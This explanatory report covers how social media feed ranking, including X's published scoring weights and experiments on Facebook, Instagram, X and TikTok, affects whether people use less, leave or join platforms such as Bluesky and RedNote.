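# How Feed Algorithms and Feed Changes Affect Whether People Leave or Join Social Media Platforms

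## How feeds are ranked and what counts as leaving a platform

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). The simplest design, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now open on a ranked feed, in which an algorithm orders posts by a score predicted for each user. A ranked feed may reorder the posts in a chronological feed, but it usually also adds recommendations, which are posts from accounts the user does not follow. A ranked feed made up largely of recommendations is called a For You feed, after TikTok's main page and X's default tab.

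Users often say that an algorithm, or a change to one, has made them want to quit. To find out whether they do quit, a researcher has to know what the platform changed and what its users did next. Both can be hard to determine, because a company can alter a feed thoroughly by editing one number, and people can stop using a platform without closing their accounts.

### From candidate posts to a screen

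X has published versions of its ranking code since March 2023, most fully in August 2026, so its For You feed is a good example. Other ranked feeds work in broadly the same way, with different numbers.

When a user opens the app, the system first collects a few thousand candidate posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts that look promising for that user. A single model then ranks both sets together, according to X's notes to its January 2026 release.

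That model does not predict whether a post is good or relevant. It makes about sixty separate predictions for each post: how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, and also how likely the user is to mute or block the author, report the post or press "not interested". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined an earlier version of the code, calls each of these predictions a head. The score is a weighted sum of them:

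score = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … + wₙ × Pₙ

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take one action on this post, and each w is the weight that people at the company chose for that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour.

Filters run before and after scoring. The early ones remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The later ones check for spam and rule-breaking, and are stricter for recommendations than for posts from followed accounts. The system picks 50 posts and displays 35, which leaves spares in case some are removed late. It then places advertisements and suggested accounts around the posts.

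After summing a post's score, X adjusts it in several ways before showing the feed. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep at least 25%.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the sum. Hutchinson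 (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, told a marketing audience that replies are worth about 5 points per action, although X's developers had already added a note to the code rejecting that reading.

How a feed ranks posts can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a user follows one account that posted a holiday photo and another that posted a provocative opinion, and the model predicts more likes for the photo and more replies for the opinion. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records that X cut the reply weight from 13.5 in its 2023 code to 5 in its August 2026 code. The weights for likes and reposts were the same in both.

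| | Holiday photo | Provocative opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost (weight 1) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score with reply weight 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.300 |
| Score with reply weight 5 | 0.170 | 0.130 |

The photo's first score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.255. The opinion ranks first with the older reply weight, and the photo ranks first with the newer one. The order flips at a reply weight of 9. Moving the weight past that point changes the user's feed even if the posts, the user and the model's predictions stay the same.

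X has made such changes deliberately. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes one documented in the August release, under which an original post can carry a reply weight of 20 instead of 5 if the user and the poster follow each other. If the holiday photo came from such a friend, it would score 0.32. What a formula rewards also affects the tone of a feed. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's algorithm prioritized engagement above all else in building the For You feed, and that self-identified Democrats got more ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The exact reason for the difference is unclear.

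Dissatisfaction affects a post's score only through the actions the model predicts. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would press "not interested" on the provocative post, the August weights would lower its score of 0.130 by 0.043, about a third. But Antipov's list of actions does not include leaving the platform. A user who finds the feed tiresome but gives no negative feedback affects the ranking only by responding less.

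The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms adjust their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated its published file once. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes to the recommendations in October 2026. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of each new release, reported that by early December the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708. Findings about "X's algorithm" from 2023 therefore describe a formula that X no longer uses. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also objected that outsiders cannot check that the published code is the code X runs.

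The same Slashdot item quotes the news site TechCrunch describing For You as "the default feed you see when you open the app". People get the default if they do nothing, so a change to it reaches everybody, including those who have never thought about ranking. Some platforms provide an opt-out, a setting that turns ranking or personalisation off, but users have to know that it exists, find it and like the result.

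Letting users choose their feed also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people who choose a chronological feed are probably more experienced or more irritated than other users. If they later quit at a higher rate, irritation may be why they both chose that feed and left.

### Degrees of leaving and joining

People seldom leave a platform on a set date and with notice. The table lists the usual degrees of leaving and how each appears to researchers.

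| Grade | What the user does | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Less use | Opens the app less often or for less time | Visible in the platform's own logs or in tracking software on the user's device |
| No more posting | Goes on reading but stops writing | Public, though a silent reader and an absent user look alike from outside |
| Second account elsewhere | Joins a rival and keeps the old account | Visible on the rival platform, if someone can match the two accounts |
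| Dormancy | Stops using the account without closing it | Depends on the cut-off: 30 silent days and 180 silent days give different counts |
| Deletion | Closes the account | Usually public, though a suspension can look the same |

People don't have to go through these in order. A person may stop posting for good and still read every day, or delete an account in anger and open a new one a month later. Researchers use "multi-homing" for using several competing platforms at once, and "migration" for moving some or all of one's activity from one platform to another. *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys* (Solomonik, Ruiz and Heuer, 2026), a survey of US users' platform histories, also borrows the term "platform swinging" for moving back and forth as needs or features change.

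Joining also happens in degrees. Signing up may take a minute, and some people may do it only to reserve a name. Some of those who sign up start following accounts, reading and perhaps posting, and fewer are still active months later. Retention is the share of users who remain active after a given time, and churn is the share who do not. Of a hypothetical 1,000 people who open accounts in the same week, 600 might follow anyone at all and 200 might be active three months later. The platform could truthfully announce 1,000 new users, but its lasting gain would be 200. Its rival might lose fewer than 200, because some of them would have kept both accounts.

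Many academics who joined Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, kept using X. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) matched academics on X with Bluesky accounts and counted opening a Bluesky account as a move. By early 2025, 18.6% of those who had moved had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not. Another 17.9% of the movers were inactive on X, so more than three in five were still using it.

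The researchers chose their definition because they wanted to study partial exit, so their count of movers differs widely from the number of people who left the platform entirely.

Counting Bluesky sign-ups also misses people who became inactive on X without joining Bluesky. Among academics who never opened a Bluesky account, 31.4% were inactive on X. Movers made up only 18% of the panel, so inactive non-movers outnumbered inactive movers by about eight to one. Some of the non-movers may have gone to other platforms, and others may have lost interest. These figures don't show that joining Bluesky keeps people active on X, because the movers had been unusually heavy users to begin with.

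### Push, pull and mooring

Studies of migration between platforms often sort its causes into three groups. As Solomonik and colleagues summarise them, dissatisfaction pushes users away from a platform, the attraction of an alternative pulls them toward it, and the difficulty of switching, called mooring, keeps them where they are. In the simplest version, a person moves when push and pull together outweigh mooring.

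The best-known mooring is the network effect, meaning that a platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A user who leaves alone gives up an audience and contacts, and the new platform offers little of either until those people join too. This is why many people can dislike a platform for a long time while few leave. For the same reason, a small extra grievance can have a large effect on people who were already close to leaving and none on everyone else.

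A feed algorithm can act as a push, a pull or a mooring. Unwanted recommendations are a push. A rival's For You feed is a pull, since it can entertain a newcomer who follows nobody. Ranking may also be a mooring, because X's model uses a stored representation of each user as well as recent behaviour, and a new account elsewhere starts without that history. One redesign can alter all three at once, for instance by annoying longstanding users while making the feed more enjoyable for new ones.

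### What the evidence can show

Evidence on these questions comes from asking people, from experimenting on them and from tracking where they go.

Surveys and interviews, which collect stated reasons, are the most direct way to learn about motives, and they can reach people who left one platform and joined no other. But people reconstruct their reasons afterwards, sometimes years later, and often with a list of options written by the researcher. People can also dislike a feed without being ready to give it up. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants clearly distinguished the posts that tend to draw engagement from the posts they thought an ideal feed should favour. Someone can sincerely hold that view and keep using the feed. "I left because of the algorithm" is therefore good evidence of how someone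 understands their departure, but much weaker evidence that they would have stayed with a different feed.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to different feeds at random and compare what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in use too large to be due to chance must come from the feed. Departures are harder to study this way because they are rare.

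Suppose that 1% of users quit in a given month and that a new feed raises the figure to 1.2%. With 1,000 people in each group, we would expect 10 departures against 12, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the experiment would need about 43,000 people in each group. Platforms can run trials of that size, but outside researchers rarely can, and they usually measure time spent or posts read over a few weeks instead.

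Experiments that change only some users' feeds also leave the rest of the network unchanged. When a few thousand people switch to a chronological feed, the accounts they follow still write for a ranked one. The results show what happens when an individual user's feed changes, which may differ from what would happen if the whole platform changed.

Account openings, deletions and activity logs show what people did, often for very large numbers and without relying on anyone's memory, but they don't show why. An academic who opened a Bluesky account in November 2024, when sign-ups in the panel peaked after the US election, may have objected to X's feed, its owner or the election result, or may have followed a colleague. Timing seldom identifies the reason, because redesigns, policy changes and political events tend to happen close together. Researchers get closer to a cause when an outside event,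 such as a court order that shuts a platform in one country, affects some users but not others who are otherwise similar.

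## What happens to use when ranking is switched off or on

People generally use a platform less when they lose its ranked feed, and in company tests the drop in use has lasted for months or years. This is evidence against the idea that ranking drives most people away, but the trials mostly measured time or activity, and few counted how many people left.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known trial, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), ran during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta to enroll more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. They randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the default ranked feed.

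People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of platform staff and academics, gives the average drop in time spent as 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

The switch changed which posts people saw as well as their order. On both platforms, people saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, whose share of the feed rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook users also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. So we can't tell from the trial which of these changes made people spend less time on the platforms. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

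Some of the lost time went to competitors. Guess and colleagues found that people on Instagram's chronological feed spent more time on rival apps such as TikTok and YouTube, which rank their own feeds. That is a partial migration by this report's definition, and the loss of ranking caused it. But it doesn't show that anyone gave up Instagram, because people who already had several apps could open a different one more often.

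Average time also doesn't show whether people used a platform less or left it. The 20% fall in average time on Facebook could mean that everyone used it a fifth less, or that one person in five quit and the rest changed nothing. The truth is probably much nearer the first.

### X in 2023

The Meta trial tested only the removal of ranking. On X, researchers could test switching ranking on as well as off, because users could choose between a ranked For You tab and a chronological Following tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran their trial in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

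The survey company YouGov approached 13,265 members of its US panel for the study. Only people who said they used X at least several times a month could take part, and 6,043 completed the first survey. About 76% of them had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and asked them to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. The 4,965 people who completed that survey fall into four groups, according to the feed they started on and the feed they were assigned.

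| Feed before the trial | Assigned feed | People | Said they used X at least as much as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 76.8% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 580 | 82.1% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 1,918 | 80.5% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 1,841 | 78.9% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut their use than those who stayed on it. Among people who started on the ranked feed, those who moved to the chronological feed were 1.6 points more likely to cut their use, a difference that chance could easily explain. An index combining several survey questions about engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched to the ranked feed and fell by a statistically insignificant 0.06 when they switched away from it.

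The estimates are too uncertain to conclude that switching ranking on affects use and switching it off doesn't. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2-point effect of switching it on runs from 0.7 to 9.7 points, so the true effect could be as small as the 1.6 points found for switching it off, or smaller. There is a plausible reason for a real difference, though. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved to the ranked feed began following new accounts it had shown them, and that people who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they already had. A former user of the ranked feed may therefore have a better chronological feed than someone who never had ranking. The researchers offered this to explain why the ranked feed moved some political opinions in a conservative direction and its removal did not move them back, but it could apply to use as well.

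More surprisingly, switching people who had started on the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their use of X on average. These people had chosen the chronological feed over X's default. They were also slightly older than the others, were more likely to have a college degree, and used X more often. If ranking drove people like this away, the switch should have reduced their use.

About a fifth of people said they used X less than before, whichever feed they had. That summer, Twitter became X and Meta launched a rival, Threads. The feed setting changed the share who cut back by only a few percentage points, so most of them cut back for other reasons.

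### Assignment, compliance and dropout

The figures from X are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed the researchers assigned to them, even if they ignored the assignment. Researchers keep these people in the comparison because they are not a random selection. Someone who strongly dislikes the ranked feed, for example, may switch back to the chronological one. If the researchers left such people out, the ranked group would contain only people who could tolerate the feed, and the feed would look more popular than it was.

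An intention-to-treat effect understates what the feed does to people who use it. Suppose a ranked feed adds 10 minutes a day for everyone who sees it, but one in ten of the people assigned to it never does. The average gain for the whole group is 9 minutes. Dividing 9 by 0.9, the share who saw the feed, gives the 10-minute effect. This calculation works only when nobody in the comparison group can get the ranked feed.

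On X, about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among a smaller group who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, 89% were on the assigned feed. The estimated effects for people who complied were close to the intention-to-treat effects.

Dropout is a bigger problem for a study of leaving. About 18% of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. The researchers give a dropout rate of about 22%, which implies that they counted from a larger starting group. That rate was almost the same for the two assigned feeds, but people who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who kept theirs (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers used Lee bounds, which estimate how far a result could shift if the extra dropouts had all been extreme cases, and concluded that dropout didn't meaningfully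 affect their findings.

That check supports the comparison among people who were still using X, but it helps less with people who quit. Someone who quit in the third week had less reason to return for a survey about X, and anyone who did return would appear in the table only as someone who used X less.

### Tests inside the companies

Platforms can run much longer trials on their own users. In a common design called a holdout, a company withholds a new feature from a small random group and compares that group with everyone else, sometimes for years. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had kept groups on a chronological feed this way. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and had lower retention, and the gap persisted for months or years.

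The workshop report gives no figures for that loss of retention, and it uses the word more broadly than this report does, counting monthly users, daily users and sessions as measures of it. A person who goes from opening an app every day to every other day lowers the figures for daily users and sessions without having left.

In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. The time they spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter began withholding its ranked timeline from one group in 2016, and that group saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a paper published in 2022. Posts seen and time spent are different measures, so the larger drop on Twitter doesn't show that its users valued ranking more.

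*Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes a 2018 Facebook test, based on leaked documents. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) dates the test to February 2018 and puts the group at 0.05% of users, which would have been about a million people. According to the summary reproduced in Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline*, engagement fell significantly and people hid 50% more posts, yet Facebook earned more money from them. The blog attributes this to people scrolling for longer and so seeing more advertisements. But time spent fell in the semi-chronological test, which may be the same one. Either way, a company that looked only at revenue over a short trial could have concluded that removing the ranking was a success.

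Twitter's holdout also shows why it matters that the company, rather than the users, chose who got which feed. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, compared two groups of Twitter users. One never received the ranked timeline. The other received it by default but could switch it off, and between 1% and 10% did. The second group spent more time on their timelines on average, so ranking increased use. But within the second group, people who had switched ranking off spent more time than those who had kept it, which wrongly suggested that ranking reduced use. Adjusting for twelve characteristics, including account age and numbers of followers and tweets, did not correct the error.

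Milli and colleagues suggest two explanations. The people who opted out of ranking may have been a minority who use Twitter more without it, in which case the setting worked as intended. Or they may have been heavy users who would have spent a lot of time there anyway. The X trial gives some support to the second explanation, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were less likely to cut their use when they moved to the ranked one.

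But the Twitter study provides little evidence about whether people leave. It included only people who had visited Twitter at least once during the period and had used a single kind of timeline throughout, so it left out anyone who had stopped visiting altogether.

The most recent company figure comes from Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, who told an Australian press briefing on 10 September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch off the app's recommendation system, and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Mosseri was objecting to a draft Australian law on opt-outs. The briefing also launched a publicity series of celebrities discussing how algorithms shape what they see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

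Instagram made the measurement itself and did not publish the test, so outsiders don't know how many people took part, how long they went without ranking or which actions counted as engagement. "As much as" suggests that the figure is the largest fall Instagram has seen, and the typical fall may be much smaller.

Mosseri's figure looks far worse than the 10% fall in time on Instagram in 2020, but both could be right because likes and comments may fall faster than time spent. Instagram had also added many more recommendations to its feed by 2026, so a user who gave up the ranked feed lost more than one who did so in 2020.

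### A feed in random order

Only one of these experiments gives a clear estimate of leaving. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the experiment replaced the personalised feed of about 2 million randomly chosen users with posts drawn at random from everything in their language. Another 6 million users kept the normal feed. The analysis covers 231,814 fairly active Hindi-speaking users, of whom 63,041 had the random feed. Users were not paid and did not know they were in an experiment.

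In the first month the random feed changed their use as follows.

| Measure | Average with normal feed | Change with random feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 7.1 hours | −2.5 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | −35 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | −6.4 | −35% |
| Logins | 21.6 | −1.3 | −6% |
| Chance of leaving the platform | 3.0% | +0.6 points | +20% |

Removing personalisation slightly raised the number of users who left, from 30 to 36 in every 1,000. The sample was large enough to rule out chance.

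Leaving also accounts for very little of the lost time. Even if the six extra leavers per 1,000 users had all quit on the first day, and would otherwise have spent the average seven hours on the app, their departure would have lowered average use by less than three minutes. Average use fell by about two and a half hours, almost entirely because people who stayed spent less time on the app, though they opened it nearly as often as before.

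In a later survey of more than 8,000 users, people who had previously seen the most hateful or abusive posts reported spending more time on other platforms if they had received the random feed. This group's viewing had also fallen the most. People who had seen the least abusive material showed no such pattern.

These results probably overstate the effect a chronological feed would have on a platform like Facebook. A random feed is a harsher change than a chronological one, since it ignores whom a user follows as well as what the user likes. TipTop's users also had less to lose by leaving than people with friends and an audience on a platform. They seldom followed one another and spent an average of about 14 minutes a day on the app, while Indian social media users spend more than 140 minutes a day on social media in total.

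A figure like 0.6 points is a net effect, so ranking can reduce departures overall and still drive some people away. Suppose that, among 1,000 users, a ranked feed keeps 10 who would otherwise have left and drives away 4 who would otherwise have stayed. An experiment would correctly find that ranking prevents a net 6 departures per 1,000, but the 4 who left would also be right to blame the algorithm.

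### Changing the ranking without removing it

Switching a ranked feed off entirely is also unusual. When users protest, they are often objecting to a platform replacing one ranking with another. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested changes of that kind on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could alter their ranked feeds on all three platforms between September 2024 and February 2025. One group kept the platforms' own rankings. The other five each received a different alternative, such as a feed that promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, or one that added news from credible outlets.

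Active time, averaged over the five alternatives, fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes are small partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the phone apps saw the usual feeds there. The researchers also excluded anyone who had removed the extension within a week, which would include people who immediately disliked the new feed.

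The rise on X, though small, is important because it shows that replacing a company's ranking with one designed for a purpose other than engagement doesn't always reduce use. X's ranking evidently wasn't the best possible one even for holding attention, at least among these users. Trials that compare ranked with chronological feeds can't show this, because they only test ranking against no ranking.

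### From using less to leaving

The people in these trials differ from the people who might leave. All of them were using the platform when the trial began, so the trials excluded anyone the ranking had already driven away. The X trial recruited people who used the platform at least several times a month, and two-thirds of them used it every day. People about to quit were less likely to meet that requirement or to agree to take part for seven weeks.

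Payment may also have kept some people from leaving. Participants in the X trial earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the second survey, and up to $10 in all if they also ran the browser extension both times. That is a small reward for seven weeks, but opening X takes so little effort that someone who would have drifted away may have kept using the app until the money arrived. Kalra's experiment avoids this problem, which is a reason to give its figure for leaving more weight than TipTop's low profile would suggest.

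The early results of a feed change can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. Such a reversal is unlikely for the choice between ranked and chronological feeds, because the loss of use persisted in the long holdouts.

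A small effect on leaving can also grow with time. If TipTop's monthly leaving rates of 3.0% with the normal feed and 3.6% with the random feed had held for a year, about 69% and 64% of users would have remained. The experiment does not show that the rates held. The most easily annoyed users may have left in the first month, after which the two rates would have converged.

All of these experiments changed some people's feeds while the rest of the network carried on as usual, so the hardest thing to infer from them is what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Company holdouts have the same limitation, since they measure only what happens to viewers.

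If a platform took ranking away from everyone, each person's drop in activity could cause further drops, because other users would have fewer posts to read and receive fewer replies. For example, if the change made each person 20% less active, and every 10% fall in other people's activity made a user another 3% less active, the first 20% would cause a further 6%, then another 1.8%, and so on, for a total loss of about 29%. The 3% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure on a large platform.

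Other reactions could have the opposite effect. Mosseri argued that brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed, and Constantin replied that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. Without that reward they might eventually post less, and a chronological feed might then be more pleasant than the one in the trials. Instagram users who lost their ranked feed in 2020 could also find ranked feeds on TikTok and YouTube, and a change that applied to every platform would remove that reason to leave.

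Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated giving every user on a network a chronological feed and found that engagement fell only modestly. Their model first estimates which posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweet and how often each account posts, and then estimates the chance that the user retweets them. They fitted it to five years of Italian Twitter data on retweets of politicians and news outlets. The model's monthly averages for retweets per user had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, but were nearly always too low.

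That result is some evidence that the loss wouldn't spiral, but the model leaves out the most important reactions. It takes the number of posts by politicians and news outlets from historical data, so they can't post less when their audience shrinks. It also measures engagement only by retweets and doesn't represent people who move to another platform.

The X and TipTop trials also included only people who already had accounts, and Kalra left out anyone who joined after the experiment began. The trials therefore can't show how ranking affects newcomers who follow nobody and would have an empty chronological feed.

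## How recommendations draw people to a new platform

Someone who opens an account and follows nobody has an empty chronological feed. To fill it, they have to find accounts worth following while knowing little about who is on the platform. Some people won't bother, so a platform that relies on follows can lose them before they see anything they like.

The older solution is to connect newcomers with people they already know. In the survey by Solomonik and colleagues, one participant joined Facebook because their daughter invited them, and another because their mother was already keen on it. TikTok can import a new user's phone contacts and their Facebook and Instagram friends, and Threads let people bring over the accounts they followed on Instagram.

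Existing friends do little to draw people to a platform while it is small. If 1% of Americans have joined, a newcomer with 150 friends will find one or two of them there on average. A feed of recommendations can show posts from any of the more than three million other members. The newcomer doesn't have to know any of them, as long as the platform has enough posts this person will enjoy.

### How a first feed becomes personal

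TikTok (2023) says its app invites new users to choose categories of interest, such as pets or travel. People who skip this step get a general feed of popular videos. Their first likes, comments and replays then lead to more personal recommendations, and each later response adjusts the feed again.

TikTok gives a lot of weight to whether a user finishes a longer video and little to whether the user and creator live in the same country. According to its guide to the recommendation system, TikTok uses such signals to predict a score for each video, so its basic method resembles X's. TikTok also includes some videos that don't match the user's known interests, partly to find out what else the user might like.

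The same system can help a newcomer who wants to post. TikTok says an account's follower count is not a direct factor in recommendations, so a first video can reach strangers. On a platform with only chronological feeds, someone with no followers has almost no audience.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the feed adapts by running 42 automated accounts between June and August 2024. Each account simulated an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched. If it did, the bot liked the video, watched it again up to three times and followed its creator. If not, the bot moved on after 5–10% of the video. Most bots ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos. The researchers then checked when the share of matching videos began to climb.

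| Bot's interest | Average videos watched before the feed shifted | Matching share of all videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

Most of the shifts came within the first 200 videos, which the researchers equate to about an hour and a half of browsing. The matching videos had fewer likes on average than the rest, so the feeds were moving from popular videos to more specialised ones. But even in the strongest cases, about a third of the videos were unrelated to the bot's interest.

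A person would probably give weaker signals than these bots, which responded in three ways to every matching video, however many they had already seen. The researchers also had no neutral accounts for comparison, because TikTok removed them.

For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran pairs of new accounts in January and February 2025. The accounts in each pair behaved identically except that one either watched some videos for longer, liked some videos or followed some creators. Watching for longer had the strongest effect on recommendations, whereas two earlier audits had found that following mattered most. If the newer result is right, newcomers can personalise the feed without liking videos or following anyone.

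The researchers themselves found a flaw in that comparison. When they requested their bots' data from TikTok, the viewing history was nearly complete but most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok may not have counted the bots' likes and follows because they were made through its website, so these actions may matter more for someone using the phone app. The result for viewing time doesn't depend on likes or follows.

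A feed that adapts quickly doesn't necessarily keep people. Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that the company had studied this link for young users, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The complaint describes a "habit moment", reached when someone watches at least 260 videos in their first week with an account. It says this can take under 35 minutes, since some videos last only eight seconds. At the pace Baumann and colleagues assume, watching 260 videos would take about two hours. TikTok replied that the complaint used cherry-picked quotes and outdated documents.

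Even if the figure is accurate, it may not be the point where a habit forms. People who enjoy an app watch more of it in their first week and are also more likely to return, so those who reach 260 videos may be people who would have stayed anyway.

### TikTok's growth in the United States

TikTok arrived in the US in 2018. It had 93 million monthly users there by September 2020 and more than 170 million at the start of 2025, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling against the US competition regulator in its antitrust case against Meta. The For You feed accounts for more than 70% of the time people spend on TikTok.

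The court called the recommendation algorithm TikTok's "breakthrough innovation", but it also credited other changes. Most Americans had smartphones by then, and mobile data had become fast and cheap enough for watching videos anywhere. Older platforms had also become less interesting to their own users. After a decade on Facebook, a person's friends may be mostly old classmates and people they met once at a party, who post plenty that the person has little wish to see. Recommendations can therefore appeal to longstanding users of another platform as well as to people who have never had a feed.

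Many of TikTok's new users kept their old accounts but used them less, so counting closed accounts would have missed most of the shift. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were spending 17–26% less time on Facebook because of it. Across all active Facebook users, most of whom had not downloaded TikTok, the estimated reduction was 4–7%.

Meta had a reason to stress such losses in court, because it was arguing that TikTok was a serious competitor. But it had already spent billions of dollars changing its own apps in response to TikTok, so the estimates are hard to dismiss as a legal tactic. They show that TikTok took time from Facebook, but not how much of TikTok's appeal came from its recommendations and how much from short videos, which other platforms could also have offered in a chronological feed.

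### What rivals gained by copying the feed

Meta added Reels, a stream of short recommended videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube brought its own version, Shorts, to the US in 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three formats were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

Instagram tested the effect of Reels by withholding it from some users. Users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than those who didn't, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. According to the District Court, a similar experiment on Facebook produced similar results.

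The Reels results are strong evidence that adding a feed of recommendations can keep people on a platform, though Reels affected leaving much less than it affected time spent. If 100 in every 1,000 users would have quit Instagram without Reels, about 95 would have quit with it. Average time spent rose by nearly half. Reels mostly led people to use Instagram more, as in the trials where ranking increased use.

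In the test, users with Reels got recommendations, short videos and a new player together, so the test can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the other two. All of them could also watch TikTok, and some of those who stayed on Instagram might otherwise have left for it. The test didn't measure how many people opened an Instagram account because of Reels.

India banned TikTok in 2020. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with a weighted average of other countries where use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern before the ban. Nine months after the ban, time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group. Time on Facebook had risen by more than 60% in India and had not changed in the comparison group.

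Time on Facebook in India had already risen by more than 20% two weeks into the ban, before Facebook had Reels, its copy of TikTok. Some people evidently turned to an app they already knew, without needing that feature. Instagram's larger rise may owe more to Reels, which Instagram introduced the same year, but the comparison can't separate the effect of Reels from the effect of the ban.

After Nepal banned TikTok, most participants in the survey reported in *Regulating Social Media* (2025) named Instagram and Facebook as alternatives, and many said that Reels served much the same purpose as TikTok. YouTube attracted some of them for other reasons, including its longer educational videos.

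### The move to RedNote

In January 2025 Americans were about to lose TikTok too, under a law due to take effect on 19 January. Many opened accounts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app known in English as RedNote, and called themselves "TikTok refugees". RedNote became the most downloaded app on Apple's US App Store on 13 January, and more than three million English-speaking users joined, according to research cited in *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026). The company added a translation feature on 18 January.

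TikTok users who moved to RedNote were trying to replace a feed they might lose. *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025) lists uncertainty over the ban and TikTok's lack of openness about its algorithm among the things that pushed them out. The timing suggests that the ban prompted the move, since TikTok's algorithm had been just as opaque the year before.

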